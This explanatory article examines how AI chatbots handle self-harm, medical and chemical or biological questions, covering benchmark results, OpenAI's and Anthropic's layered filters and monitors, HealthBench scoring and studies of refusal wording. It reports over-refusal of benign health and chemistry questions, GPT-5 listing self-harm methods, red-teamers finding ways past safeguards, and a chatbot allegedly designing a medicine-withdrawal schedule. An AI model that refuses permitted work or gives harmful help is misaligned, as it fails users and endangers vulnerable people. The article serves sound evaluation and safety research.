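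Some of the differences between GPT-5 and GPT-4o are worrying. Futurism reports that GPT-5 listed methods of self-harm when asked, while GPT-4o told the user to get help. GPT-5 also agreed to write a fictional suicide note, which GPT-4o refused to do. It is more debatable whether such fiction is harmful, and the example policy in OpenAI's earlier research on Rule-Based Rewards allowed fiction involving suicide.

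The test cannot show that safe-completion caused the increase, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways. The same objection applies to OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3. The sample was also small. If the two models were equally likely to give harmful answers, and the two sets of answers were independent, a gap of at least 11 answers would appear by chance in roughly 15% of such tests. OpenAI responded that the test did not reflect its update from early October.

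The October update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, is the best evidence that conversations about distress needed their own training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version, which already had safe-completion training. For the update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how the model recognises and responds to distress.

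The table reports what OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", the share of answers that contain nothing its policies disallow. This measure does not show whether an answer is helpful.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-harm: user expresses intent** | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| **Self-harm: user wants instructions** | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| **Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania** | 27.3% | 92.6% |
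| **Emotional dependence on ChatGPT** | 50.7% | 97.6% |

OpenAI built these tests around difficult cases, including ones its existing models handled badly, so the August figures do not represent ordinary conversations. They do show that a model with safe-completion training could still fail often at tasks OpenAI had not yet trained it to handle well. The October gains came from work on those tasks. The addendum includes no separate test of medical advice.

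There is also evidence that GPT-5 still refused many harmless questions about health. In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones and gave them to 30 models. Their hardest set contains only prompts that at least 10 of the models refused. The table shows how often four of the models refused these prompts.

| Model | Biological or chemical harm | Self-harm | Medical advice | All seven categories |
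|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 83.5% | 77.5% | 52.7% | 66.8% |
| **o4-mini** | 76.9% | 59.2% | 49.1% | 60.3% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 31.4% | 39.4% | 60.0% | 48.2% |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 83.5% | 36.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |

GPT-5 refused more often than the older o4-mini in all three subjects shown. The refusal rates overstate how often any of these models would refuse ordinary questions, because the researchers selected prompts that many models had already refused. The self-harm percentages are consistent with a sample of only 71 prompts. Some prompts may not have been entirely harmless, since the researchers kept any that four of seven automatic moderators approved. A count of refusals also doesn't show whether GPT-5 offered useful alternatives, which safe-completion training encourages.

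Claude Opus 4.1 refused prompts about biological and chemical harm as often as GPT-5 did, but refused less than half as many prompts about self-harm. A model can therefore be very strict about dangerous substances without being equally reluctant to discuss self-harm.

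## Extra safeguards for chemical requests and their cost to legitimate users

Developers now add other safeguards to refusal training to keep their models from helping with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic run automated filters that check prompts and answers, and OpenAI gives vetted researchers fuller answers than it gives the public. The filters stop some dangerous answers that the model would have given, but they also block legitimate work. Most published figures on both effects come from biology, and few cover chemistry separately.

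### Why refusal works badly for chemistry

People use knowledge about dangerous chemicals every day. Teachers explain which reactions give off toxic gas so that students can avoid them. Doctors and poison-control specialists need to know how a substance injures the body, how much is harmful and how to treat exposure. Engineers at chemical plants need to know what could make a reaction run out of control. Someone planning to hurt others might ask many of the same questions, and it is rarely possible to tell from a single question who is asking.

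The danger depends largely on how detailed and complete the answer is. A warning never to mix two products protects people, while full instructions could help someone do serious harm. OpenAI's rule on illegal drugs similarly allows general descriptions but not recipes. But a poison specialist may need an exact dose, and a plant engineer an exact temperature. Refusing the whole subject denies people even safety warnings, and giving only general answers still leaves out the details these specialists need.

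### What GPT-4's testers found

In the weapons tests described earlier, GPT-4 sometimes saved its expert testers several hours of research. OpenAI concluded that this would mainly help people without formal scientific training. It also noted that a weapon-maker needs more than information, and that export controls and licensing often make the materials and laboratory equipment hard to get.

GPT-4 was more likely to make mistakes in longer answers, and more likely to be vague or wrong when asked for multi-step instructions. Its wrong answers often sounded persuasive. It could modify some known biochemical compounds, including harmful ones, but the testers could not get it to design new ones.

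Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, interviewed one of the testers, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations. Kahn spent about ten hours with GPT-4, mostly using a version that lacked safety measures, and "didn't think it was that scary". John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who studies how to evaluate AI systems, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle to making such weapons, but worried about the time GPT-4 could save. Gaulkin reports that there was no rigorous comparison of GPT-4's speed with other methods. OpenAI doesn't say how many questions its own comparison used, so the saving of several hours is best treated as an observation by a few experts.

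Models' vague and mistaken answers gave some protection in 2023, but later models are much better at practical laboratory questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, even though it declined to answer some of them. Human virologists averaged 22.1%.

### The "High capability" designation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat and cause severe harm. It reaches the next level, Critical, if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could do all the engineering without human help.

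ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, was the first release that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold and was acting as a precaution. OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5 Thinking a month later. By July 2026, it had given the designation to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI also rates GPT-6 Astra as High, but still below Critical.

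The designation covers chemistry, but the evidence for it comes from biological tests. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritizes these tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. The tests it lists for Astra involve viruses, proteins, DNA and biological laboratory work, so they provide little direct evidence of how much Astra could help someone make a chemical weapon.

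### Filters around the model

OpenAI's safeguards for High models have several layers:

1. **Safety training:** the model learns to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed practical help on dual-use subjects.
2. **Topic classifier:** a fast model checks whether the conversation concerns a risky field.
3. **Reasoning monitor:** if it does, a second model compares the content with a list of threats and blocks dangerous answers.
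4. **Account enforcement:** automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse and can restrict or ban a user.

GPT-5.6 has an additional check that reads the model's activations while it writes an answer. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether to block it.

Safety training alone doesn't prevent every unsafe answer. When biologists with doctorates tried to get forbidden information from ChatGPT agent, the model responded safely to 87.9% of their most challenging prompts, leaving about one in eight for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI later hired 19 such experts to test GPT-5 Thinking. In about 380 hours, they reported 46 possible ways past its safeguards. OpenAI thought three of these yielded information of practical use for a biological weapon, and says its monitor would have blocked all three. OpenAI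 also expects that an attacker would need repeated help over weeks or months, so it worries less about a single answer getting past one safeguard.

OpenAI published accuracy figures for the filters in 2025. The topic classifier found 96.0% of biology-related content, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. Wrong flags have little effect on users, because a flag only sends the conversation to the monitor. On a set of deliberately hard cases, the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, but about 35 of every 100 items it flagged were not dangerous. OpenAI chose to catch as much as possible and accepted that the filters would sometimes block safe uses.

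The 2025 classifier and the list of threats behind it covered only biology. The 2026 system also covers chemistry and blocks, for instance, help with scaling up a restricted process, but its published accuracy figures are only for biology and cybersecurity. On OpenAI's biology test set, it caught 87.7% of dangerous prompts, 89.7% of dangerous answers and 94.8% overall. If the overall figure counts a conversation as caught when either check flags it, two independent checks would have caught about 98.7%. The lower reported figure suggests that the two checks tend to miss the same conversations. OpenAI gives no matching figure for how many safe conversations the system blocks.

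### Rare misuse and frequent false alarms

Even an accurate filter will mostly block legitimate users if very few users are malicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100,000 chemistry prompts is malicious and that a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would block about 500 legitimate ones and at most one malicious one. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.05% would still leave about 50 false alarms for each malicious prompt.

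For the same reason, the monitor's test results are a poor guide to everyday use. Roughly 65% of what it flagged was dangerous, but the test set contained many dangerous cases, and the proportion would be far lower in ordinary traffic.

Knowing something about users can help a developer reduce the number of legitimate prompts blocked for each malicious one. Suppose a developer identifies a small group of accounts in which 1 prompt in 100 is malicious. In that group, the same filter would block about one legitimate prompt for every two malicious ones. Even a much cruder filter that wrongly blocks 20% of legitimate prompts would produce about 20 false alarms per malicious prompt in this group, compared with about 20,000 if the developer used it on everyone.

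### Stricter and looser limits for different users

GPT-6 Astra can apply this idea within the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Astra's safe completion rate on biological prompts was 97.7% at the stricter setting. OpenAI gives no over-refusal rate alongside that figure.

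The stricter setting makes sense only if OpenAI flags the right people. A toxicologist might often ask about poisons, which an automated system could flag as a pattern of misuse. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. Companies that build products on its models can attach an identifier to each user, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the others.

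OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme loosens the limits for vetted life-science organisations. They can get detailed answers to some dual-use questions, though OpenAI still blocks the highest-risk help. OpenAI reviews the institution and the intended use, and continues to monitor the account. Because the programme is limited to life-science organisations, it may not help an industrial chemist or a school teacher. It also requires approval in advance, which a hospital doctor facing an unexpected poisoning is unlikely to have.

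### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses constitutional classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. It designed them mainly to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in a random sample of 5,000 ordinary user conversations, they raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant.

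Anthropic initially said this was not a substantial increase. Its later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), says that the refusal rate and a 23% increase in computation made the system less practical to deploy. The new version refuses 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the new version saves computation by screening every exchange with a lightweight probe of Claude's activations and passing only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. This adds about 1% to computing costs.

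The false-alarm rate can be much higher for chemists than the average over all traffic. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry and every false alarm fell on them, an average rate of 0.38% would mean that the filter wrongly blocked 38% of chemistry conversations, and a rate of 0.05% would mean 5%. The real figures are probably lower, since some false alarms must fall on other subjects, but Anthropic's averages don't show how much lower.

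The false-positive rate also depends on how broadly the developer defines the forbidden area. Five months after reporting the 0.05% rate, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but chose it because misuse could be catastrophic and because blocking biology let it release the model to people in other fields. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the classifiers also screened for chemistry, and flagged prompts either went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 or were refused.

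Users soon complained. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Anthropic admitted it had made the safeguards too strict and was working to reduce false positives in biological research.

### Test results for biology and chemistry

OpenAI has tested several generations of models on biological prompts without the outside filters. The percentages below are the share of safe responses to severe and dual-use prompts, and the share of benign prompts that were not wrongly refused.

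| Type of prompt | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| **Dual-use** | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| **Benign** | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many benign prompts (30.4% versus 15.2%). GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost no benign prompts but was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5. Astra then cut unsafe responses to severe prompts from 5.7% to 0.2%, while refusals of benign prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. That rise may be due to chance, but OpenAI does not give the number of prompts needed to check. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures.

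An outside test found a clearer drawback for legitimate users. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. Answers that did not substantively address the prompt counted as refusals, so these figures include some evasive answers.

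None of these results comes from chemistry. The closest evidence is from the broader tests described earlier. *Health-ORSC-Bench* puts biological and chemical harm in a single category, so it gives no separate figure for chemistry. *OpenSafeIntent* has a category for dangerous substances, but its tasks were generated with an AI model, not collected from working chemists. Counts like these also cannot measure how often safeguards keep toxicologists or clinicians from getting answers they need, or how that affects their work.

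### Are the false alarms worth it?

The argument for accepting false alarms is that the worst harms could be so severe. Suppose that a filter causes 500 false alarms for each malicious prompt it stops, and that 1 in 10,000 of the malicious prompts it stops would otherwise have led to an attack. Preventing one attack would then take 5 million false alarms. If each wasted ten minutes of someone's time, the total would be about 400 years of full-time work. Many people would accept even that much lost time to prevent an attack that could kill thousands.

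The conclusion depends heavily on how likely a malicious prompt is to lead to an attack. If only 1 malicious prompt in 10 million would have done so, the burden on legitimate users for each attack prevented would be a thousand times greater. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this probability, and OpenAI says its GPT-4 testers were not trying to assess how likely anyone was to use the model to develop such weapons. The safeguards also help less if the attacker can easily find the same information elsewhere.

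OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-5 that it was being cautious, and that refusing benign questions was more likely than letting dangerous information through. It also justifies trusted access by arguing that broad restrictions may unnecessarily hold back legitimate research. A critic quoted by The Register objects to the power this gives companies, and predicts that in the long run people will not accept a few firms deciding what information they can have.

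Ten minutes is also too low an estimate for some users. A doctor treating a poisoned patient may not have ten minutes, and a blocked experiment could delay a useful drug or a safer industrial process. Filters can also hinder safety research. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. OpenAI had a similar problem when it gave Astra 60 questions about practical obstacles to making a biological weapon. Astra answered 38 correctly and declined or only partly answered 16, so OpenAI could only place its score between 63% and 90%.

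## What a good answer to a medical or self-harm question requires

Even when no filter blocks a question, a model can fail the person asking by getting a fact wrong, missing the signs of an emergency or lecturing someone who already feels ashamed. OpenAI now grades medical answers against detailed standards written by physicians. In October 2025 it also updated ChatGPT, with help from mental health experts, to respond better to people in distress. Other researchers have studied how refusals are worded and how people react to them. People still disagree about how long a chatbot should keep talking to a suicidal user, and one family blames such conversations for their son's death.

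### From restricting medical advice to grading it

Under OpenAI's policies of early 2023, declining to answer a medical question could count as correct. Three years later, the company was promoting ChatGPT as a source of health information. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask it about health and wellness, for example to understand laboratory results or prepare for an appointment.

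OpenAI defines a good answer with help from more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. They look for places where an answer sounds too confident, lacks important context or should urge the person more directly to get care. Researchers turn this feedback into criteria for grading models. An answer that only says "see a doctor" rarely meets these criteria, but leaving out that advice when someone needs urgent care is a serious fault.

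OpenAI also compared ChatGPT with physicians, who wrote answers to typical health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 answers and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians'. GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs and failed to ask for needed information less often than the physicians did. The test compared only written replies. A doctor seeing a patient can examine them and ask follow-up questions, so the result does not show that ChatGPT is better than an appointment.

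### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench is OpenAI's public test of answers to realistic health conversations. For each conversation, physicians write a rubric of things the answer should do or avoid, and a language model checks the answer against it. The criteria cover accuracy, safety, communication, completeness, use of context and advice on when to seek care. HealthBench Professional uses the same method for the kinds of questions clinicians ask.

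In an invented example, a user has had headaches since starting a new medicine. The rubric gives 8 points for listing symptoms that need urgent care, 6 for asking what else the user takes and 6 for explaining possible causes clearly. It subtracts 5 points for a confident diagnosis. An answer that lists the urgent symptoms and explains the causes, but also makes a confident diagnosis, gets 9 points out of 20, or 45%, while a bare refusal gets 0.

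Long answers have an advantage under this system because they have more chances to meet the criteria. A model could raise its score by adding every warning it can think of, even if this made the answer harder to use. OpenAI therefore adjusts scores for length:

*adjusted score = raw score − p × (length − 2,000) / 500*

An answer loses *p* points for every 500 characters above 2,000, where *p* is 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for the original HealthBench and 3.92 for HealthBench Hard. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

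The table gives the HealthBench Professional results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Raw score | Average length (characters) | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score was 8.7 points higher than GPT-5.5's. Most of that gain came from meeting more of the criteria, and nearly 2 points came from writing shorter answers. Astra's further gain of 4.2 points had little to do with length. OpenAI first reported Astra's score as 63.4, then corrected it to 64.7 on September 22, 2026, after finding an error in its test setup.

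The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 before the adjustment (55.6 against 58.4) but slightly higher after it (57.0 against 56.5). *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger reversal on HealthBench Hard. KMed-31B, a medical model, was ahead of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 before the adjustment but scored 25.25 after it, against 41.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.97 for Opus 5. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

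The size of the length penalty also affects the measured gain. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that clinical fine-tuning raised an open model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points, while its answers grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. Adjusting for length at 1.47 points per 500 characters, OpenAI's rate for HealthBench Professional, reduced the gain to 4.6 points. With OpenAI's rate for the original HealthBench, the gain would disappear.

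Very short answers can also do badly. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents whose answers to HealthBench Professional scored worst when they were under 2,000 characters, because they left out points the rubrics required. Limiting the length of the longer answers cut their average from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and raised the system's score slightly, from 61.66 to 62.72.

OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking further progress because the best models are approaching the limit of what the original HealthBench can measure. All five models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 95.1 and 95.6 on HealthBench Consensus, another version of the test.

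### Why a higher score does not show fewer refusals

HealthBench averages many qualities into one score. A model can improve its score by getting more facts right or identifying more emergencies, even if it refuses just as often. Suppose a model refuses 5 of 100 questions, scoring nothing for them, and averages 60 on the rest. Its overall score is 57. If a newer model refuses 10 questions but averages 72 on the rest, it scores 64.8, almost 8 points higher despite twice as many refusals.

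The length adjustment also slightly favours refusals. A refusal of 100 characters would gain about 5.6 points on HealthBench Professional and 14.9 on HealthBench Hard. A good answer would still score much higher, but a refusal could beat a poor one. *MeditronFO* reports a small open model whose average raw score on HealthBench Hard was below zero, so it would have scored higher with answers that neither earned nor lost points.

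Some published scores leave out refusals. When OpenAI tested Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, it substituted Claude Opus 5's answers for requests that Anthropic's service refused, so Fable 5.1's score of 58.1 partly reflects another model's answers. The earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9, just above GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI excluded both Fable models from MedChemBench, its internal medicinal chemistry test, because they refused most of the questions. A model that does well on clinicians' questions can still be of little use to a chemist working on new medicines.

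Measuring over-refusal requires a separate count, like the one Zhang and colleagues made for GPT-5. HealthBench scores cannot show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra would refuse fewer of the prompts in that study than GPT-5 did.

### Questions about medicines

Someone who asks about the safe limit for a common medicine may be a parent reading a label, a nurse checking a prescription or a person thinking of suicide. Refusing them all would deny the parent a safety warning, but giving them all the same detailed answer could help someone hurt themselves.

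A good answer to the parent would give the kind of safety information printed on the packaging and explain when to call a poison centre. If the user had earlier written about wanting to die, a good answer would respond to that, ask whether they were safe and withhold details that could be used for self-harm. The question might be worded identically in both cases, so the model has to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart.

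OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which harmful intent is usually not clear from any single message. It also ran the tests with an extra safeguard, safety context, which combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. The company reports significant gains over earlier models on all the tests. But because safety context links conversations, a person who wrote about a bereavement last month may get an unusually guarded reply to a routine question about a prescription.

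Models can also mistake ordinary conversation for a request for medical advice. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed a man who had told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He had not asked for a diagnosis, and the reply made him feel that the chatbot was no longer on his side.

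Too much help with medicines can be dangerous even if the user has no wish to die. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for her to come off the medicine that controlled her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

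A safety check that screened only for suicidal intent could miss a request like the one alleged. Refusing without explanation would also be risky, because a patient determined to stop a medicine may do so without knowing the danger. A better answer would explain why stopping can be dangerous, urge the patient to talk to the prescriber first, and help them prepare for that conversation, without giving a schedule for stopping.

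### The October 2025 update

OpenAI's rules for conversations about suicide already called for empathy and crisis numbers, but GPT-5 often failed to follow them in difficult cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains how the company tried to fix this. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, rating the safety of models' answers or advising on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in these conversations and used them to train the model and measure its progress.

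In one published example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In the model answer, ChatGPT takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It offers simple steps for calming down, suggests contacting a professional or a trusted friend, gives a crisis number and asks what feels most frightening.

OpenAI estimates that the update reduced the rate of responses falling short of its desired behaviour in ordinary ChatGPT use. The rate fell by about 65% in conversations about self-harm and in those involving psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, and by about 80% in those involving emotional dependence on the chatbot. The self-harm estimate includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement.

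Three tests compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 on difficult self-harm conversations. The last two come from the system card addendum discussed earlier.

| Test | August | October | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reply follows OpenAI's desired behaviour** | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| **No forbidden content when the user expresses intent** | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| **No forbidden content when the user wants instructions** | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

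The 77% and 91% scores are the most relevant to the quality of a reply, because a cold answer with no dangerous information could pass the other two tests. Automated systems graded all three tests. In a separate comparison, clinicians judged that the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o in 630 difficult self-harm cases.

Across all the subjects they reviewed, the clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree about half the time, so the clinicians clearly shared a standard. A score of 91% means that an automated grader found the answers consistent with OpenAI's guides, but some clinicians would probably have judged them differently.

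OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The update also coincided with changes on other subjects, according to OpenAI's addendum. The share of answers without forbidden content rose from 72.0% to 80.0% in tests of non-violent illicit advice and from 78.2% to 83.4% in tests of violent illicit advice. The rate of made-up answers in a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. These changes could be side effects of the work on distress, but OpenAI does not say what else was in the update. The addendum does not measure over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the model became better at recognising illicit requests or just more cautious.

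### Stricter rules for users under 18

OpenAI applies stricter rules when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. The OpenAI system card for Astra lists sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and access to age-restricted products among the areas with stricter limits than for adults. The model must not take part in romantic roleplay with a teenager, encourage dangerous challenges or present itself as a replacement for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, it should encourage them to talk to a parent, teacher, counsellor or another trusted person.

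Some of the protection comes from the product around the model. ChatGPT limits certain sensitive content for teenagers, suggests breaks during long sessions and gives parents tools to manage their children's use. For Astra, OpenAI also included teen safety in the model's later training so that it would apply the limits more consistently. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas tested, including self-harm, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

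These tests check that the model respects the limits for teenagers and avoids risky answers. They would not detect a model so strict that it withheld support. A stricter refusal would not help the adolescent quoted earlier, who sometimes needed to talk about self-injury. Age prediction can also be wrong, so some adults get the rules for teenagers and some teenagers get the rules for adults.

### The wording of refusals

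Some self-harm requests have to be refused, and the wording of the refusal can make the person feel cared for or condemned. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified refusals using ideas from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in social situations. They gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and recorded whether each model complied and, if it refused, what reason it gave and how it phrased the refusal.

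About 40% of the refusals of self-harm requests took what the researchers call a negative stance, meaning that they presented the request or the user's intention as wrong. An invented example is "What you're asking for is wrong." Such a reply could add to the shame that many people who self-harm already feel, and Li and colleagues point out that clinical guidance calls for a non-judgmental attitude. A model could withhold the same information without taking a negative stance by saying "I can't help with that, but I'm worried about you."

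The models adapted to the subject. They expressed more empathy and apologised more often about self-harm than about any other group of harms, and they took a negative stance on it least often. But across all subjects, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, while only 6% cited the model's own rules. Empathy could also sound judgmental. When refusing requests about violence, some models suggested that the user might need mental health care, which implied that the user was ill.

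The OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released by early 2026 did so in 0–4%. This change makes little difference to someone who wants a dangerous recipe, but other forms of warmth did not consistently replace the apologies.

The 40% figure is approximate because the main part of the prompt set had only ten prompts for each of 14 kinds of harm, and a language model did most of the labelling. The model's labels for negative stance matched human labels in 91% of the cases checked. Li and colleagues studied only the text of the refusals, so they could not tell whether a judgmental refusal made users feel worse or less willing to seek help.

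### How people experience refusals

Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals who provide such support, all in the United States. They then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Thirteen of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal.

In the survey, participants rated the effect of example refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to the neutral midpoint. The ratings varied widely and the sample was small, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance. Most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, which probably made the ratings lower than they would be for typical refusals.

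In the interviews, users described painful refusals as a sudden change in someone they had come to trust. One felt "kind of betrayed" despite knowing the chatbot was a machine following safety rules. Another said the first refusal she received made her feel ashamed, as though she had brought up something improper.

Some chatbots steered the conversation away from a subject without openly declining to discuss it. One regular user found this harder to deal with than a blunt refusal because she could no longer tell when a safety rule was shaping the reply. Safe-completion could cause the same problem, but a model can reduce it by stating clearly what it is leaving out, as GPT-5 did in the fireworks example.

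Users preferred refusals that attributed the limitation to the chatbot. One user praised the companion app Replika for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. They also wanted the model to ask what they meant before deciding that a message was dangerous. Professionals assess suicide risk in a similar way, asking a series of questions and responding more urgently as the answers become more worrying.

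Opinions on referrals were mixed. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it had been right. A woman with a disability worried that calling a crisis line could bring the police to her home, and thought it was insensitive to suggest she take a walk outside. The professionals generally supported referring people to human care because they considered chatbots too unpredictable to rely on in a crisis. Tang and colleagues suggest offering several realistic options suited to the person's circumstances.

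### PsychoSafe: training supportive refusals

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, tried to teach a model to refuse in a more supportive way. Their method covers suicide and self-harm, substance use, weapons (including chemical ones), violence and sexual crimes. A PsychoSafe refusal has four parts:

1. It declines clearly but kindly.
2. It offers a brief step for calming down or helping oneself, based on an established psychological method.
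3. It suggests suitable outside help.
4. It ends with a short, supportive message.

The researchers wrote 14 model refusals and matched them to 8,019 harmful prompts from existing collections. They then tested the method with the open model Qwen3.5-27B, both by putting detailed instructions in the system prompt and by fine-tuning the model on the prepared refusals.

A language model graded the answers to 500 new prompts on whether they refused, used a psychological method, pointed to outside help and were relevant to the user's message. To check for side effects, the researchers also used XSTest, which mixes safe questions that sound dangerous with unsafe ones.

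| Version of the model | Overall quality (0–100) | Relevance (1–5) | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generic system prompt** | 71.9 | 3.90 | 12.4% | 63.0% |
| **PsychoSafe system prompt** | 92.0 | 4.52 | 24.0% | 78.5% |
| **Fine-tuned, generic system prompt** | 82.7 | 3.37 | 4.8% | 15.0% |

The PsychoSafe system prompt improved refusal quality by 28% over the generic prompt, mainly because the model suggested outside help and used psychological methods more often. But it also nearly doubled refusals of safe questions, even though the instructions were to treat educational questions as ordinary ones.

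The fine-tuned model almost always refused the harmful prompts and suggested help, but its replies were less relevant. It sometimes treated factual or harmless questions as crises, and it mistook some victims of violence for people planning it. Anthropic's early chatbots had a similar fault, recommending therapy whenever users expressed any displeasure. Training on only 14 model refusals probably taught the fine-tuned model to repeat a formula instead of responding to the individual.

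The fine-tuned model fulfilled none of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench but refused only 15.0% of the unsafe questions in XSTest. Barmina and colleagues attribute the low refusal rate to questions outside the five areas they trained on. That may not be the full explanation, because SORRY-Bench also covers many subjects outside those areas. The two tests used different automatic graders, and the XSTest grader may have misclassified some supportive refusals as answers.

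Another weakness of the quality score is that it rewards several things the PsychoSafe instructions tell the model to do, much as the checklist used by Goel and colleagues matched their clinicians' protocol. The PsychoSafe researchers say that only a carefully safeguarded study with people could show whether these refusals make anyone safer.

### The dispute over staying in the conversation

Clinicians who object to bare refusals worry that these responses leave a person alone at a dangerous moment. One professional told Tang and colleagues that a hopeless or depressed user would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". The *Model Spec*'s rule against ending such conversations reflects this concern.

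A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine raises the opposite worry, that a chatbot can do harm by continuing to talk. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had spent hours a day talking with ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed on October 22, accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence, defective design and failure to warn users.

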